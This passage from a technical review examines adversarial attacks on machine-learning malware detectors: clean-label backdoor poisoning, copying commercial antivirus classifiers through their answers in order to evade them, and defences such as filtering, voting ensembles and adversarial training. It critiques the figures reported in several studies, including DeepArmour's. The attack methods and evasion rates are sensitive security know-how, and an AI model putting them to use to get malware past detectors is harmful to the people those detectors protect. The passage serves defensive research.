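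So little poison probably has such a large effect because the same five programs produced both the poison and the test files. Each program tends to make the same kinds of change to every file, and the model may have learned to treat those changes as signs of harmless software. If so, the attack is close to a backdoor, with those changes as the trigger.

The attacker in this experiment needs no access to the vendor's computers or to the model. But the jump to 92.8% requires every poisoned file to receive a benign label. That is plausible if the vendor relies on one weak classifier, but much less so if it consults dozens of scanners, including the leading products. The family set also lacks variety. A model trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type set, so a vendor with more diverse data shouldn't expect the same numbers.

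### The Drebin relabelling

When Li and colleagues rescanned apps labeled benign in the Drebin dataset, at least one scanner flagged 12,496 of them, or 23% of those tested. They suspected a poisoning attack, but some of these apps were probably malware that had evaded the earlier scans. Such malware gets a benign label whether or not its author meant to affect training data.

The researchers had used cryptographic hashes to find the apps, so the files were identical and only the verdicts had changed. The original verdicts dated from before 2015, and scanners detect more malware over time. Most of the flagged apps were now listed as adware or Trojans. The line between adware and acceptable advertising depends partly on each vendor's policy, which can also change.

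A single flag is also weak evidence that an app is malicious. VirusTotal runs about 70 scanners. If each wrongly flagged 0.3% of benign files, and their errors were independent, 19% of benign files would get at least one flag. Real scanners share some of their errors, which lowers the figure, but false alarms could still account for many of the 12,496 flagged apps. Showing that the data was poisoned would require signs of intent, such as a common source or a shared pattern among the flagged apps, and Li and colleagues report none.

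Deleting the flagged apps left 42,333. This removed real errors, but it probably also removed harmless apps that look suspicious, which are among the hardest to classify. A detector may therefore be more accurate on the cleaned data than on the apps people actually install.

### Backdoors

Suppose 6,000 benign programs in a training set of 600,000 share a combination of feature values that no malware in the set has. The model can lower its loss by treating this combination as a sign of harmless software. Later malware with the same combination then gets a lower malware score, perhaps low enough for the model to classify it as benign.

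Severi and colleagues chose the combination using SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its features to estimate how strongly each one pushes the answer towards "malicious" or "benign". One version of their attack takes the most influential features and gives them values that are rare or have little influence, so that the existing data contains little competing evidence. Another copies a set of values that already occur together in real benign programs. The existing data then contains more competing evidence, but the poisoned files look ordinary.

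In the first experiments, the attacker could set any feature freely. With 1% of the training data poisoned and a mark of 8 features out of 2,351, a model built from decision trees recognised less than 3% of the marked malware. Its accuracy on unmarked files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Corrupting a neural network required a larger mark. The network recognised about 5% of the marked malware when the mark had 32 features, and less than 1% when it had 128.

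Real programs restrict the attacker much more. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their software could set reliably in an arbitrary Windows file. When they made a mark from these features and again poisoned 1% of the training data, the decision-tree model still caught between 56% and 83% of marked malware, depending on how they chose the values. In another test, an attacker with a substitute model and a fifth of the training data used the less conspicuous kind of mark and reduced detection by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and about 40 points at 4%.

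The researchers tried to add marks to 100 benign and 100 malicious programs, then ran the results in an isolated environment. Every benign program that could be marked kept its benign label, as the attack requires, but only 61–66% of the marked malware still did harm. The method also worked on other formats. Detection of marked malicious PDF files fell to 21% on average when 1.5% of the training data was poisoned, and detection of marked Android malware fell to 43% when 2% was poisoned.

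A high success rate doesn't prove that poisoning caused the misclassifications. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) reproduced the attack on Windows files and found that even a network trained on clean data misclassified almost 90% of marked malware. The mark consists of values typical of benign software, so adding it is an evasion attack even without poisoning. They also tested Jigsaw Puzzle, an Android backdoor that protects only one malware family, chosen by the attacker. Its mark never caused a clean model to misclassify malware, so the poisoning was responsible for that attack's success.

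### Filtering, repair and provenance

The obvious defence is to remove poisoned files before training. Severi and colleagues tested three filters against the marks made from 17 features. The best was an isolation forest, which looks for samples that are easy to separate from the rest. The table gives the isolation forest's results for the decision-tree model with 6,000 poisoned files in its training set.

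| Values in the mark | Marked malware caught, no filter | Caught after filtering | Poisoned files removed | Clean benign files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 59.4% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Low influence | 55.8% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| Copied from benign programs | 83.2% | 83.7% | 204 | 8,927 |

The filter stopped the crude marks completely but hardly affected the mark copied from benign programs, and it also removed about 4% of the clean benign files. A filter based on clustering did somewhat better against the copied mark, finding 1,607 of the poisoned files, but it also removed 115,282 clean ones. The isolation forest worked only on a reduced set of the 32 most important features. It found about 1% of the poisoned files when run on the full set, so the defender has to guess which features the attacker used.

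In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) show that the attacker's choice between a strong mark and a hidden one is less strict than these results suggest. They kept the mark's features fixed, varied only the values, and poisoned 1% of the training data. They counted an attack as successful only when a clean model caught the marked malware and the poisoned model did not, which excludes malware that the mark alone would have disguised. The table compares four ways of choosing the values on two generations of EMBER. The success rates are for models trained without the filter.

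| Values in the mark | Success, 2018 data | Poison the filter finds, 2018 | Success, 2024 data | Poison the filter finds, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Copied from benign programs | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Low influence, but found together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |

The last three kinds of mark kept most of their effect while the filter missed at least 70% of the poisoned samples. In these tests, the attacker put the mark on benign files that resemble malware. When the benign files were chosen at random, the rarest values had a success rate of only 15.7% on the 2024 data, so an attacker also needs to know which files to poison. Utomo and colleagues averaged three runs of each test, and in some tests the runs differed widely. They altered only feature vectors, not programs.

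Filtering requires the training data, which a company that buys a trained model doesn't have. Nguyen and colleagues designed their defence for such companies. It first trains a new network on clean files to imitate the suspect model's internal activity, and identifies which parts change most. It then adds a little noise to the suspect model and trains it further on clean files, periodically pushing those parts in the opposite direction from normal training. On Windows files, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from about 99% to 15–18%, while five simpler kinds of retraining had no effect. On Android apps, the rate fell from 83–100% to 1–13%.

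The repair reduced accuracy on Windows files from about 99% to 96.5%, or roughly 5,000 more errors on a test set of 200,000 files. If all the extra errors were on benign files, the false positive rate would have risen by about five percentage points, far more than most vendors could accept. The repaired model also caught much more marked malware than a clean model does, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more files. *PBP* also requires clean data. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes a defence that needs no separate clean set and works with any type of model, and reports that it reduces attack success while keeping false positives low.

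Data provenance means recording where each file came from and using that record to decide how far to trust it. A vendor could limit how much of the training set comes from any one source and give more weight to files that its own staff have checked. Severi and colleagues assumed that vendors have a small trusted collection, but they tested only filters, and none of the other poisoning studies here measured the effect of provenance checks. An attacker could spread 6,000 files over many accounts, so a limit on each source would help only if the vendor could link the accounts.

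Rescanning old files before each retraining is a simpler precaution. It should catch some mislabelled malware, because scanners improve with time, as they did with Drebin, but it does nothing against a clean-label backdoor, whose poisoned files really are benign. Attackers may also be able to influence when a model is retrained. Vendors can time retraining with drift detectors, which signal that new files no longer resemble the training data, and *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) targets these detectors together with the classifiers.

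### Copying a model through its answers

An exploratory attack can produce a working copy of a detector. The attacker submits files, records how the detector classifies them, and trains a model to give the same classifications. To use fewer queries, the attacker can find the files that the current copy classifies with the lowest confidence, submit those next, and train again. This is active learning, a standard way to train a model with fewer labels, and here the victim's detector supplies the labels.

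A stolen copy of a classifier turns a black-box attack into nearly a white-box one. An antivirus product usually returns only "malicious" or "benign", but the copy returns a probability and, if it is a neural network, also provides a gradient the attacker can follow. The attacker can query the copy millions of times without anyone noticing, but files altered to evade the copy must still evade the original.

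In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) measured how well an attacker could copy and evade three public classifiers and four of the ten leading antivirus products for home users, using only their yes-or-no answers. The best copies of the public classifiers gave the same answer as the original on 97.8% to 99% of files, using less than 4% as much data as the original training set. Copies of the antivirus products reached at least 97% agreement with at most 4,000 queries.

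Malware altered to fool the best type of copy evaded two of the public classifiers 35% to 70% of the time. Against two of the antivirus products, most copies gave evasion rates above 40%, but none worked well against the other two. Attacking the target directly succeeded more often, but it was very slow against a real antivirus product, and the vendor could easily detect it if the product was online.

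High agreement between a copied detector and the original can be misleading, because two detectors that are each 97% accurate must agree on at least 94% of files, even if neither has learned anything from the other. A better test is whether the copy reproduces the original's mistakes. In *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues copied 11 antivirus products, one of which, FProtect, classified only 66.2% of their test files correctly. Its copy agreed with it on 97.9% of the files, so the copy must have shared at least 93% of its errors.

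Yang and colleagues' copies reached 97.4% agreement across all 11 products, while Rigaki and Garcia's best method for antivirus products reached 94.7% on the same files. Yang's team gained the difference by training each copy to predict both the product's verdict and which small parts of the file that verdict depended on. This took about 67 queries per malicious file examined, or more than six million per product for the training malware alone. The products set no limit on queries.

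Malware altered using the copies' predictions as a guide evaded the products 83.8% of the time on average. Two general-purpose attacks that used only the copies' verdicts succeeded 9.4% and 20.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues checked whether the altered programs still worked for only 48 samples, and 44 did. Their study also covers only the static part of each product, where most verdicts depended on a few bytes, much as signatures do. It therefore shows how much a scanner's answers reveal, but is weaker evidence about products that rely on learned models or on behaviour.

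An attacker may not need to query the classifier at all. If a product classifies files on the user's machine, its model is installed there, and anyone who buys the product can take it apart. *MAB-Malware* (2020) reports that researchers studying a product from the security company Cylance found that it exempted certain families of programs, including an online game, to avoid false alarms. The exemption was enough to construct an attack. Reverse engineering takes time and has to be repeated for each product, but it can expose rules that a copy trained on the product's answers would not reproduce exactly. A stolen component can also help in attacking a product that combines several components.

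### Limiting what the answers reveal

A vendor can withhold confidence scores, but Rigaki and Garcia's attack did not use them. It can add noise to the scores or give some wrong answers, but a wrong answer from an antivirus product means that it misses malware or blocks a harmless program. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) likewise concludes that, for machine learning in general, preventing theft may require giving up some accuracy. Watermarking trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, so that its owner can later recognise a copy. Rigaki and Garcia point out that checking for the watermark requires access to the stolen model, which a malware author has no reason to publish.

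Limits on queries disrupt honest users less. A cap of 100 files a day would stretch 4,000 queries over 40 days and make the millions used by Yang and colleagues impractical for a single account. A vendor can also look for suspicious sequences of queries instead of judging each one separately, as *MalProtect* (2023) does for malware detectors. Both measures require the vendor to see the queries, so they can't stop an attacker from running unlimited queries on a product that scans offline.

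Regular updates give a classifier little protection against an attacker who copies it slowly. Yang and colleagues compared their copies of seven products with later versions of those products, and average agreement fell only from 97.5% to 95.9% in seven months. They used the same test files throughout, so agreement may have fallen further on new malware. Even so, an attacker who spends 40 days building a copy can expect it to remain useful for some time.

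## DeepArmour: feature cleaning, voting and retraining

DeepArmour is a research prototype that Ji and colleagues built in 2019 to keep a malware classifier accurate under evasion attacks. It rewrites the features to try to remove an attacker's changes, uses a vote among three different models to choose the label, and retrains those models on adversarial examples. All three defences recur in later work. However, the paper's best-known result is inconsistent with its own table.

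### Reweighting the calls

DeepArmour starts from the n-gram counts of the AICS data and replaces each count with a TF-IDF weight (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Text-mining tools use this weight to find words that set one document apart from others. Here each malware sample plays the part of a document, and each call or run of calls plays the part of a word. The weight of term *t* in sample *d* is tf(*t*, *d*) × idf(*t*), where

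tf(*t*, *d*) = *f*(*t*, *d*) / Σ *f*(*t*′, *d*), summed over all terms *t*′ in the sample,

idf(*t*) = log(*N* / (1 + *n*ₜ)).

*f*(*t*, *d*) is the number of times the term occurs in the sample, *N* is the number of samples and *n*ₜ is the number of samples that contain the term. With natural logarithms and the 12,536 training samples, idf takes these values:

| Samples that contain the term | idf |
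|---|---|
| All 12,536 | −0.0001 |
| 6,268 (half) | 0.69 |
| 125 (1%) | 4.60 |
| 1 | 8.74 |

A call that every sample makes gets a weight of almost zero, however often a program makes it. Ji and colleagues reason that such calls are common to Windows programs in general and help little in identifying the type of malware. They also expect the weighting to weaken attacks, because small changes to frequently used features will have less effect.

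The weighting suppresses an attacker's changes only if they affect common features. A term found in one training sample weighs 12.6 times as much as an equally frequent term found in half of them, so an attacker who can choose which calls to add has a reason to add rare ones. Most of the features are rare. *Intelligent Systems Design for Malware Classification Under Adversarial Conditions* (Devine and Bastian, 2019) lists 6,317,199 entries for the training set, or about 504 features per sample and 59 samples per feature. Even a common call can create rare features if it is added in an unusual place, because the runs of calls that include it may be nearly unique, and the weighting then enlarges the changes it was supposed to suppress.

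An attacker can also exploit term frequency by adding calls that every sample contains. If a program that made 1,000 calls makes 1,000 more of this kind, the added calls get almost no weight, but the weights of the program's other features fall by about half. Rescaling every vector to the same length would largely undo this, but the published formulas do not include that step.

### Turning the calls into a graph

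The other new representation is a graph. Each distinct API call is a node, and an edge runs from one call to another if the program ever made the second right after the first. The program A B A B from the first section has an edge from A to B with a count of 2 and one from B to A with a count of 1.

Each node starts with 13 numbers, ten of which encode which call it is. Giving each of the 1,111 calls its own position would have made the vectors very long, so Ji and colleagues used feature hashing, which assigns calls to a small number of positions by a fixed rule, though different calls may get the same code. The other three numbers are the call's own count, the average count of the edges leaving it and the average count of the edges entering it. For node A these are 2, 2 and 1, and for node B they are 2, 1 and 2.

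Structure2vec, a neural network for graphs, then updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors. After five rounds, a node's vector of 128 numbers reflects calls up to five steps away. The network combines all the node vectors into one vector for the whole program and predicts the malware type from that.

Ji and colleagues leave runs of three calls out of the graph because two connected edges already represent them. This loses some information, since a program that calls A, B, D, B and C in that order has edges from A to B and from B to C but never calls A, B and C in succession.

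The paper describes the graph as a way to clean adversarial samples, but building the graph doesn't remove what an attacker adds. If a program that calls A B A B makes an extra call, C, in the middle, the graph gains a node and two edges and loses the edge from B to A. In a long log, B is probably followed by A elsewhere too, so the graph would keep that edge. The graph could still help because a model that uses different features may not share the weaknesses of the model under attack.

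### Three models and a weighted vote

DeepArmour's three models are a random forest of 100 decision trees, a neural network with two hidden layers of 160 units each, and structure2vec. The design gives TF-IDF weights to the forest and the neural network, and the graph to structure2vec. Each model outputs five probabilities, one per class, and DeepArmour adds them up with weights:

**p** = α**p**(forest) + β**p**(neural network) + γ**p**(graph), with α + β + γ = 1.

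Training chooses the weights that bring **p** closest to the correct answers, and the class with the highest combined probability wins.

Ji and colleagues combine probabilities instead of labels because an attack usually pushes a program only just across the decision boundary, leaving the correct class with the second-highest probability. Suppose the neural network gives the wrong class 0.5 and the correct class 0.45, while the other two models each give the correct class 0.6 and the wrong class 0.2. With the weights from the attack tests (0.39 for the neural network, 0.30 and 0.31 for the others), the correct class wins by 0.54 to 0.32.

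The result changes if the attack makes the neural network certain of the wrong class. In the next example, the other two models give that class no probability at all, which is the most favourable case for the defender:

| Model | Weight | Wrong class | Right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neural network | 0.39 | 1 | 0 |
| structure2vec | 0.31 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.39 | 0.366 |

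The wrong class wins, although two of the three models rank the right class first. A majority vote on labels would have given the correct answer. The other two models must give the right class more than 0.64 on average to overrule a neural network that is certain of a wrong class. An attacker can often produce that certainty by continuing to follow the gradient after the label has changed.

For the tests on unaltered malware, Ji and colleagues weighted the forest's vote at 0.49, the neural network's at 0.42 and structure2vec's at 0.09. For the tests under attack, they used 0.30, 0.39 and 0.31, learned from the normal data and the adversarial samples together. A product cannot switch between two sets of weights, because its operator doesn't know which files an attacker has altered. Learning the second set from adversarial samples also gave DeepArmour some information about the attack before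 any retraining, so the attack was not entirely "unknown", as the paper describes it.

Retraining is the last of the three defences. Ji and colleagues generated adversarial samples against the neural network, added some of them to the training data with their correct labels, and trained the models again.

### The published results

On unaltered malware, DeepArmour reached an accuracy of 0.989 in ten-fold cross-validation. The random forest alone and a single decision tree also scored 0.989, so voting did not improve accuracy here. The neural network scored 0.981, structure2vec 0.905 and a support vector machine 0.800.

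These are high scores for this data. Devine and Bastian got 0.929 from a random forest, 0.917 from a neural network and 0.892 from a decision tree, though they compressed the features to at most 1,000 numbers and left every model at its default settings. The network in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) is a closer comparison because, like DeepArmour's, it had two hidden layers of 160 units. It scored 0.932, an error rate more than three times that of DeepArmour's neural network. Different training settings could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

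The misprinted training counts in Ji and colleagues' table seem to come from subtracting the wrong classes from the total. The Virus count, 11,844, is the total of 12,536 minus the 692 packed samples, and the Worm count, 11,253, is the total minus the 771 Trojans and 512 adware samples. Without this explanation, the counts might suggest that duplicated samples inflated the accuracy, since a classifier does well on test files it has already seen in training.

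For the attack tests, Ji and colleagues generated 1,929 adversarial samples with an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method, all computed on the neural network. The table gives the accuracy they report.

| Defence | Neural network alone | DeepArmour's vote |
|---|---|---|
| No TF-IDF or retraining | 0.118 | 0.675 |
| TF-IDF | 0.675 | – |
| Retraining on 10% of the samples | 0.793 | 0.81 |
| Retraining on 50% | – | 0.892 |
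| TF-IDF and retraining on 10% | – | 0.839 |
| TF-IDF and retraining on 50% | – | 0.904 |

The accuracy after retraining was measured on the adversarial samples that Ji and colleagues had held back. In the abstract, they credit the 0.839 accuracy to retraining on 10% of the samples, but the body of the paper shows that reaching it also required TF-IDF.

The 0.989 and the 0.839 come from different systems. The test on unaltered malware used neither TF-IDF nor retraining, and it used the other set of weights. Ji and colleagues give no accuracy on unaltered malware for the version that did best under attack, so it is unknown how much its defences reduce that accuracy.

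### Checking the 0.675

The jump from 0.118 to 0.675 looks like strong evidence for voting. But the adversarial samples are as unequal as the training data: 1,303 Virus samples, 308 worms, 120 Trojans, 111 packed samples and 87 adware samples. A rule that always answers "Virus" gets 1,303 of the 1,929 right, so its accuracy is 0.6755. Its precision on the Virus class is also 0.6755 and its recall is 1, which gives

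F1 = 2 × 0.6755 × 1 / (0.6755 + 1) = 0.8063.

Ji and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.6754 for DeepArmour's vote, with weighted and macro F1 both at 0.8063. The accuracy differs from the rule's only in the last digit, and the unrounded value is 0.67548, so the paper may have truncated it to four decimals.

The two F1 averages cannot be right. The "Virus" rule scores zero on four of the five classes, so its true macro F1 is 0.8063 / 5 = 0.16, and its true weighted F1 is 0.54. Both averages would be 0.8063 if the calculation covered only the classes that the classifier had predicted at least once, and the classifier had predicted only one.

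More generally, no classifier that gives every sample one of the five labels can combine this accuracy with this weighted F1. At accuracy *a*, weighted F1 is at most 2*a* / (1 + *a*), which is 0.8063 here. A classifier can reach that limit only if no class receives a sample that belongs to another, which is impossible with 626 samples misclassified. Most likely, DeepArmour labelled all 1,929 samples "Virus". Even if that explanation is wrong, the published figures are no evidence that the vote resisted the attack, because a rule that ignores the program's contents would have produced them too.

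Structure2vec was the best single model under attack, but its accuracy of 0.66 was slightly worse than that of always answering "Virus". The paper's slides summarise the attack's effect on the models other than the neural network as "Everyone drops to ~60%".

TF-IDF also brought the neural network to an accuracy of 0.675, but the network was not giving the same constant answer, since its weighted F1 was 0.665 and its macro F1 was 0.461. If the macro F1 covers all five classes, it is well above the 0.16 that a constant answer would score, and the network did recover some information about the rarer types. If Ji and colleagues again left out classes that the network never predicted, the macro F1 may mean much less. They also note that TF-IDF alone did not improve every model.

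The retraining results hold up better. If Ji and colleagues chose the retraining samples at random, the "Virus" rule still scores about 0.675 on the rest, and every result after retraining is clearly higher. With TF-IDF and 10% retraining, DeepArmour misclassified about 280 of the remaining 1,736 samples, compared with about 560 for the rule. Most of this gain came from retraining, which raised the neural network's score from 0.118 to 0.793 without voting or TF-IDF. Voting then added less than two percentage points, and TF-IDF added about three. Ji and colleagues give one figure for each test, so it is hard to know how much of these smaller gains would remain with a different random split.

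*Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) repeats the original claim, describing DeepArmour as having shown "robust performance against adversarial attacks".

### What the attack did not test

Even if correct, a score of 0.675 would be weak evidence of how well DeepArmour resists a determined attacker. Ji and colleagues computed every adversarial sample on the neural network alone, so the samples could fool the forest and structure2vec only by transferring. The design relies on the premise that most attacks work against only one type of model, but in the paper's own results the decision tree's score fell from 0.989 to below 0.68 on samples that were not aimed at it. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) had already reported an attack on sequences of API calls that worked against recurrent networks, feed-forward networks and traditional classifiers. The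 attacker needed to know only which calls the classifier monitored.

An attacker who knows about the vote can attack all of it at once by looking for

max *L*(Σ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ(**x** + **δ**), *y*), over all **δ** in *M*(**x**),

where *F*ᵢ is the output of model *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. For neural networks, the gradient of the combined output is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so the attack needs more computation but no new method. The neural network and structure2vec together hold 70% of DeepArmour's vote, and an attacker who makes both of them certain of the same wrong class wins whatever the forest's answer is. The forest has no gradient, but an attacker can train a network to imitate it. Building the graph also involves yes-or-no choices about edges, which would make the search harder.

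The samples probably could not exist as programs either. Each step of the published attack adds or subtracts 1 for every feature with a non-zero gradient, while keeping all counts at or above zero. With 106,428 features, a single step could turn tens of thousands of zeros into ones, in samples that normally have about 504 non-zero features. Ji and colleagues do not report how many features changed. An input so unlike any real program might lead a classifier to default to the largest class, which would fit the cluster of scores just below 0.675.

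A defender could catch many such samples without machine learning. In a real log, every call except the last is followed by another call. For any call A, the counts of all pairs that begin with A must therefore add up to the count of A, or to one less if A is the last call. Changing the counts independently will almost always break this rule. If an attacker edits a real program, its log will still follow the rule, so samples that break it are a poor substitute for real attacks.

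Two choices in the test favoured the defence. First, Ji and colleagues made the adversarial samples from the training data and then trained every model on the full training set, so each model had already seen the original version of every altered program with its correct label. Second, they tested the retrained models on leftover adversarial samples from the same batch, whereas a real attacker would compute new ones against the retrained models.

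The data has no benign class, so these tests don't show whether DeepArmour can keep altered malware from passing as harmless. The paper's discussion nevertheless says that the approach works for malware detection. The paper also gives no score on the competition's adversarial test set, whose attacks the team did not design.

### When a vote can help

DeepArmour's results do not settle whether voting is a good idea. Suppose that an attack fools each of three models with probability *q*, and that it fools them independently. It defeats a majority vote with probability

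3*q*² − 2*q*³.

If *q*, the chance that an altered program fools one model, is 0.1, the vote fails only 2.8% of the time. If *q* is 0.5, the vote is no better than one model, and if *q* is 0.7, it is worse, failing 78% of the time. These figures assume that the models' errors are independent. If every altered program that fools one model also fools the others, a vote among three is no safer than a single model. Li and colleagues say in their 2018 paper that the models in a vote must be accurate and their errors independent. Their competition entry was a vote among ten networks.

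Devine and Bastian tested a learned vote on the AICS data, though against random corruption of the training data and not against evasion. They trained ten types of model, then trained a further model to predict the label from the ten outputs, a method known as stacking. In one test they disturbed 20% of the features in each training sample, and in another they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on unaltered validation data was as follows:

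| Model | Normal training data | Disturbed features | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.893 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.911 |
| Stack of all ten | 0.927 | 0.926 | 0.918 |

The stack never fell far behind the best single model, and with random labels it slightly outperformed all the single models. A smaller stack of three strong models did worse than the best single model in every test. The larger stack is useful when data may be unreliable, but this benefit may not hold against evasion attacks, where the changes are not random.

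The most encouraging evidence comes from a Microsoft study, *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models* (Stokes, Wang and colleagues, 2018). It used about 2.4 million Windows files with distinct feature vectors, 43.8% of them malware. The features recorded text that the programs had unpacked in memory, API calls with their arguments, and sequences of three consecutive calls. The attacker knew the model and changed up to 20 features, one at a time, by removing signs of malware, adding signs of benign software or alternating between the two.

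An attack succeeded on more than a quarter of the malware against a single network with one hidden layer. No attack succeeded on more than about 12% against a majority vote of three networks, or about 10% against a vote of five. Voting worked better than distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities to make its output less sensitive to small changes, and better than a penalty on large weights. It had little effect on accuracy for unaltered files but took more computing time.

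A single undefended network with three or four hidden layers also kept every attack to about 12% or less, so a defender could have got much of the improvement by using a deeper network. The paper describes the gradient attack for one network but does not explain how the attacker combined the gradients of several, so it is unclear how well the attack was adapted to the vote. The attacker was also tightly limited, to 20 changes out of 50,000 features. Stokes and colleagues themselves concluded that voting only makes a gradient-guided attack more time-consuming.

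### Mixed models under stronger attacks

Classifiers that vote together need to differ for their errors to be independent. In *GAN-based Approach to Crafting Adversarial Malware Examples against a Heterogeneous Ensemble Classifier*, Al-Ahmadi and Al-Eyead (2022) took this further than DeepArmour by combining a neural network, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a random forest with three clustering methods, which group similar files without using labels. The system averages the four classifiers' probabilities, then moves each file's result towards those of files in the same clusters, on the assumption that files in one cluster probably deserve the same label.

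They attacked it with a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network learns to add API calls to a malware sample's features, while another imitates the detector's outputs and supplies the gradient. A variant, the Wasserstein GAN, trains more steadily. The table shows how much of the altered malware each detector caught.

| Detector | Ordinary GAN | Wasserstein GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.8% | 12.4% |
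| Random forest | 30.4% | 15.2% |
| Support vector machine | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| Neural network | 35.6% | 16.4% |
| Mixed ensemble | 42.8% | 19.2% |

The ensemble caught the most malware in both tests, but its lead over the best single model shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 1.2 under the stronger attack, and it still missed four fifths of the malware in that test. Al-Ahmadi and Al-Eyead do not compare it with a plain average of the four classifiers, so the clusters' contribution is unclear. Giving the clusters more than a very small influence made the system easier to fool. The comparison with single models also reports only the malware caught, so a detector that flags more files of every kind would do well.

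Dautartas and colleagues show how to attack a whole voting ensemble even when some members have no gradient. Their detector uses a weighted vote, like DeepArmour's, among two random forests and two logistic regression models. One forest and one regression model use the list of imports directly, and the other two use a version compressed by a neural network. On unaltered files, the vote had an accuracy of 0.853, slightly higher than its best member's 0.845.

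To attack the vote, they trained one neural network to reproduce its probabilities for all six classes, not just its final answer. This network was 84.6% accurate, only 0.7 percentage points below the vote. The attacker could then follow the gradient of one network instead of having to attack four models, and adding 20 imports was enough to get most of the malware past the vote. They did not run the attack against each member separately, so the vote may still have been harder to fool than any single member.

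Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, examined when combining models helps. They tested six Android detectors, including two ensembles of neural networks that they had hardened with adversarial training, against 26 attacks on two collections of apps. Combining networks improved robustness when the individual networks were already fairly robust, but its effect was unpredictable when they were vulnerable. This matches the arithmetic for a vote of three, which reduces a small failure rate but increases a large one.

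Even the hardened ensembles failed against two kinds of attack. One imitates benign apps. The other combines several versions of projected gradient descent. At each round, the attacker tries them all, keeps whichever result raises the loss most, and starts the next round from there. The ensembles also lost accuracy on unaltered apps, both malicious and benign. Li and Li found that the ensembles relied more on features that separate the two classes less well, such as a component that displays Google advertisements. They link this reliance to both the ensembles' robustness and their lost accuracy.

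Li and Li also cite earlier work on images, in which researchers defeated two defences that combined several weak ones.

### Other ways to combine models

A vote discards useful information when it turns a disagreement into a single label. In DeepArmour's worked example, one model was certain of one class while two others favoured a different one, which an analyst would want to know. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, describe a detector by Smutz and Stavrou that returns "uncertain" when too few members agree. An attacker has to fool most of the members to get past it, not just enough to change the result of a close vote. However, analysts have more work to do, since some ordinary files also produce disagreement.

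Ensemble members can also examine different parts of a program. In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) trained models on different portions of the API call sequence, so that a change in one place cannot affect all of them. An attacker who knows this could spread the inserted calls throughout the sequence. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks may weaken such defences, but argue that a defence is still worth having if it stops simpler attacks and makes the others harder to carry out.

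Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues add randomness by training many small models on different subsets of the features and picking some of the models at random for each query. The subsets favour features whose removal would hurt accuracy but whose values can shift slightly without much effect. An attacker who probes the decision boundary gets inconsistent answers and needs more queries to locate it. However, an attacker with plenty of queries could submit the same file repeatedly and average the answers. They tested the system on synthetic data, not on malware.

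A stricter rule flags a file if any member flags it. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) proposes this after finding that no single defence withstood both gradient attacks on features and attacks that alter the program file but preserve its structure. The proposal, still untested, is to train one model on the first kind of adversarial example and another on the second, so that an attacker would have to evade both at once.

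The rule's main drawback is that its members' false alarms add up. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 0.32% of benign files could together flag up to 0.64%, or about 640 in a scan of 100,000 mostly harmless files. Raising both thresholds would reduce this number, but each detector would miss more malware.

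## Adversarial training and the 2019 malware challenge

A malware classifier normally learns from programs that haven't been altered to fool it. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled altered programs to the training data so that the classifier still recognises malware when an attacker makes similar changes. How well this works depends on which changes the defender trains on. The 2019 AICS challenge tested the method in a setting where defenders had to guess which changes attackers would make.

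### Training against the worst change

The simplest form of adversarial training is a single round of retraining, as in DeepArmour. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) tried this with 20, 100 and 250 altered malware samples. Retraining made the networks harder to fool, but too many samples could raise the misclassification rate again, to as much as 79%. Networks trained on equal amounts of malware and benign software improved only with 250 samples.

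Retraining once also leaves the attacker free to compute new examples against the retrained model. The defender can prepare for this by repeatedly attacking the model during training.

Ordinary training chooses the network's weights, θ, to minimise the average loss *L*(*F*(**x**), *y*) over the training programs. An evasion attacker acts once θ is fixed, and picks the permitted change **δ** that raises the loss most. The loss on an attacked program is then max *L*(*F*(**x** + **δ**), *y*). Li and colleagues choose θ to keep this loss low as well as the ordinary one:

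min E[*L*(*F*(**x**), *y*) + max *L*(*F*(**x** + **δ**), *y*)].

In this min-max objective, the minimum is over θ, the maximum is over all **δ** in *M*(**x**), and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's search problem, so the defender can use projected gradient descent to look for a damaging change. The defender then holds that change fixed, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on both the original and changed programs, and repeats the search with the new weights.

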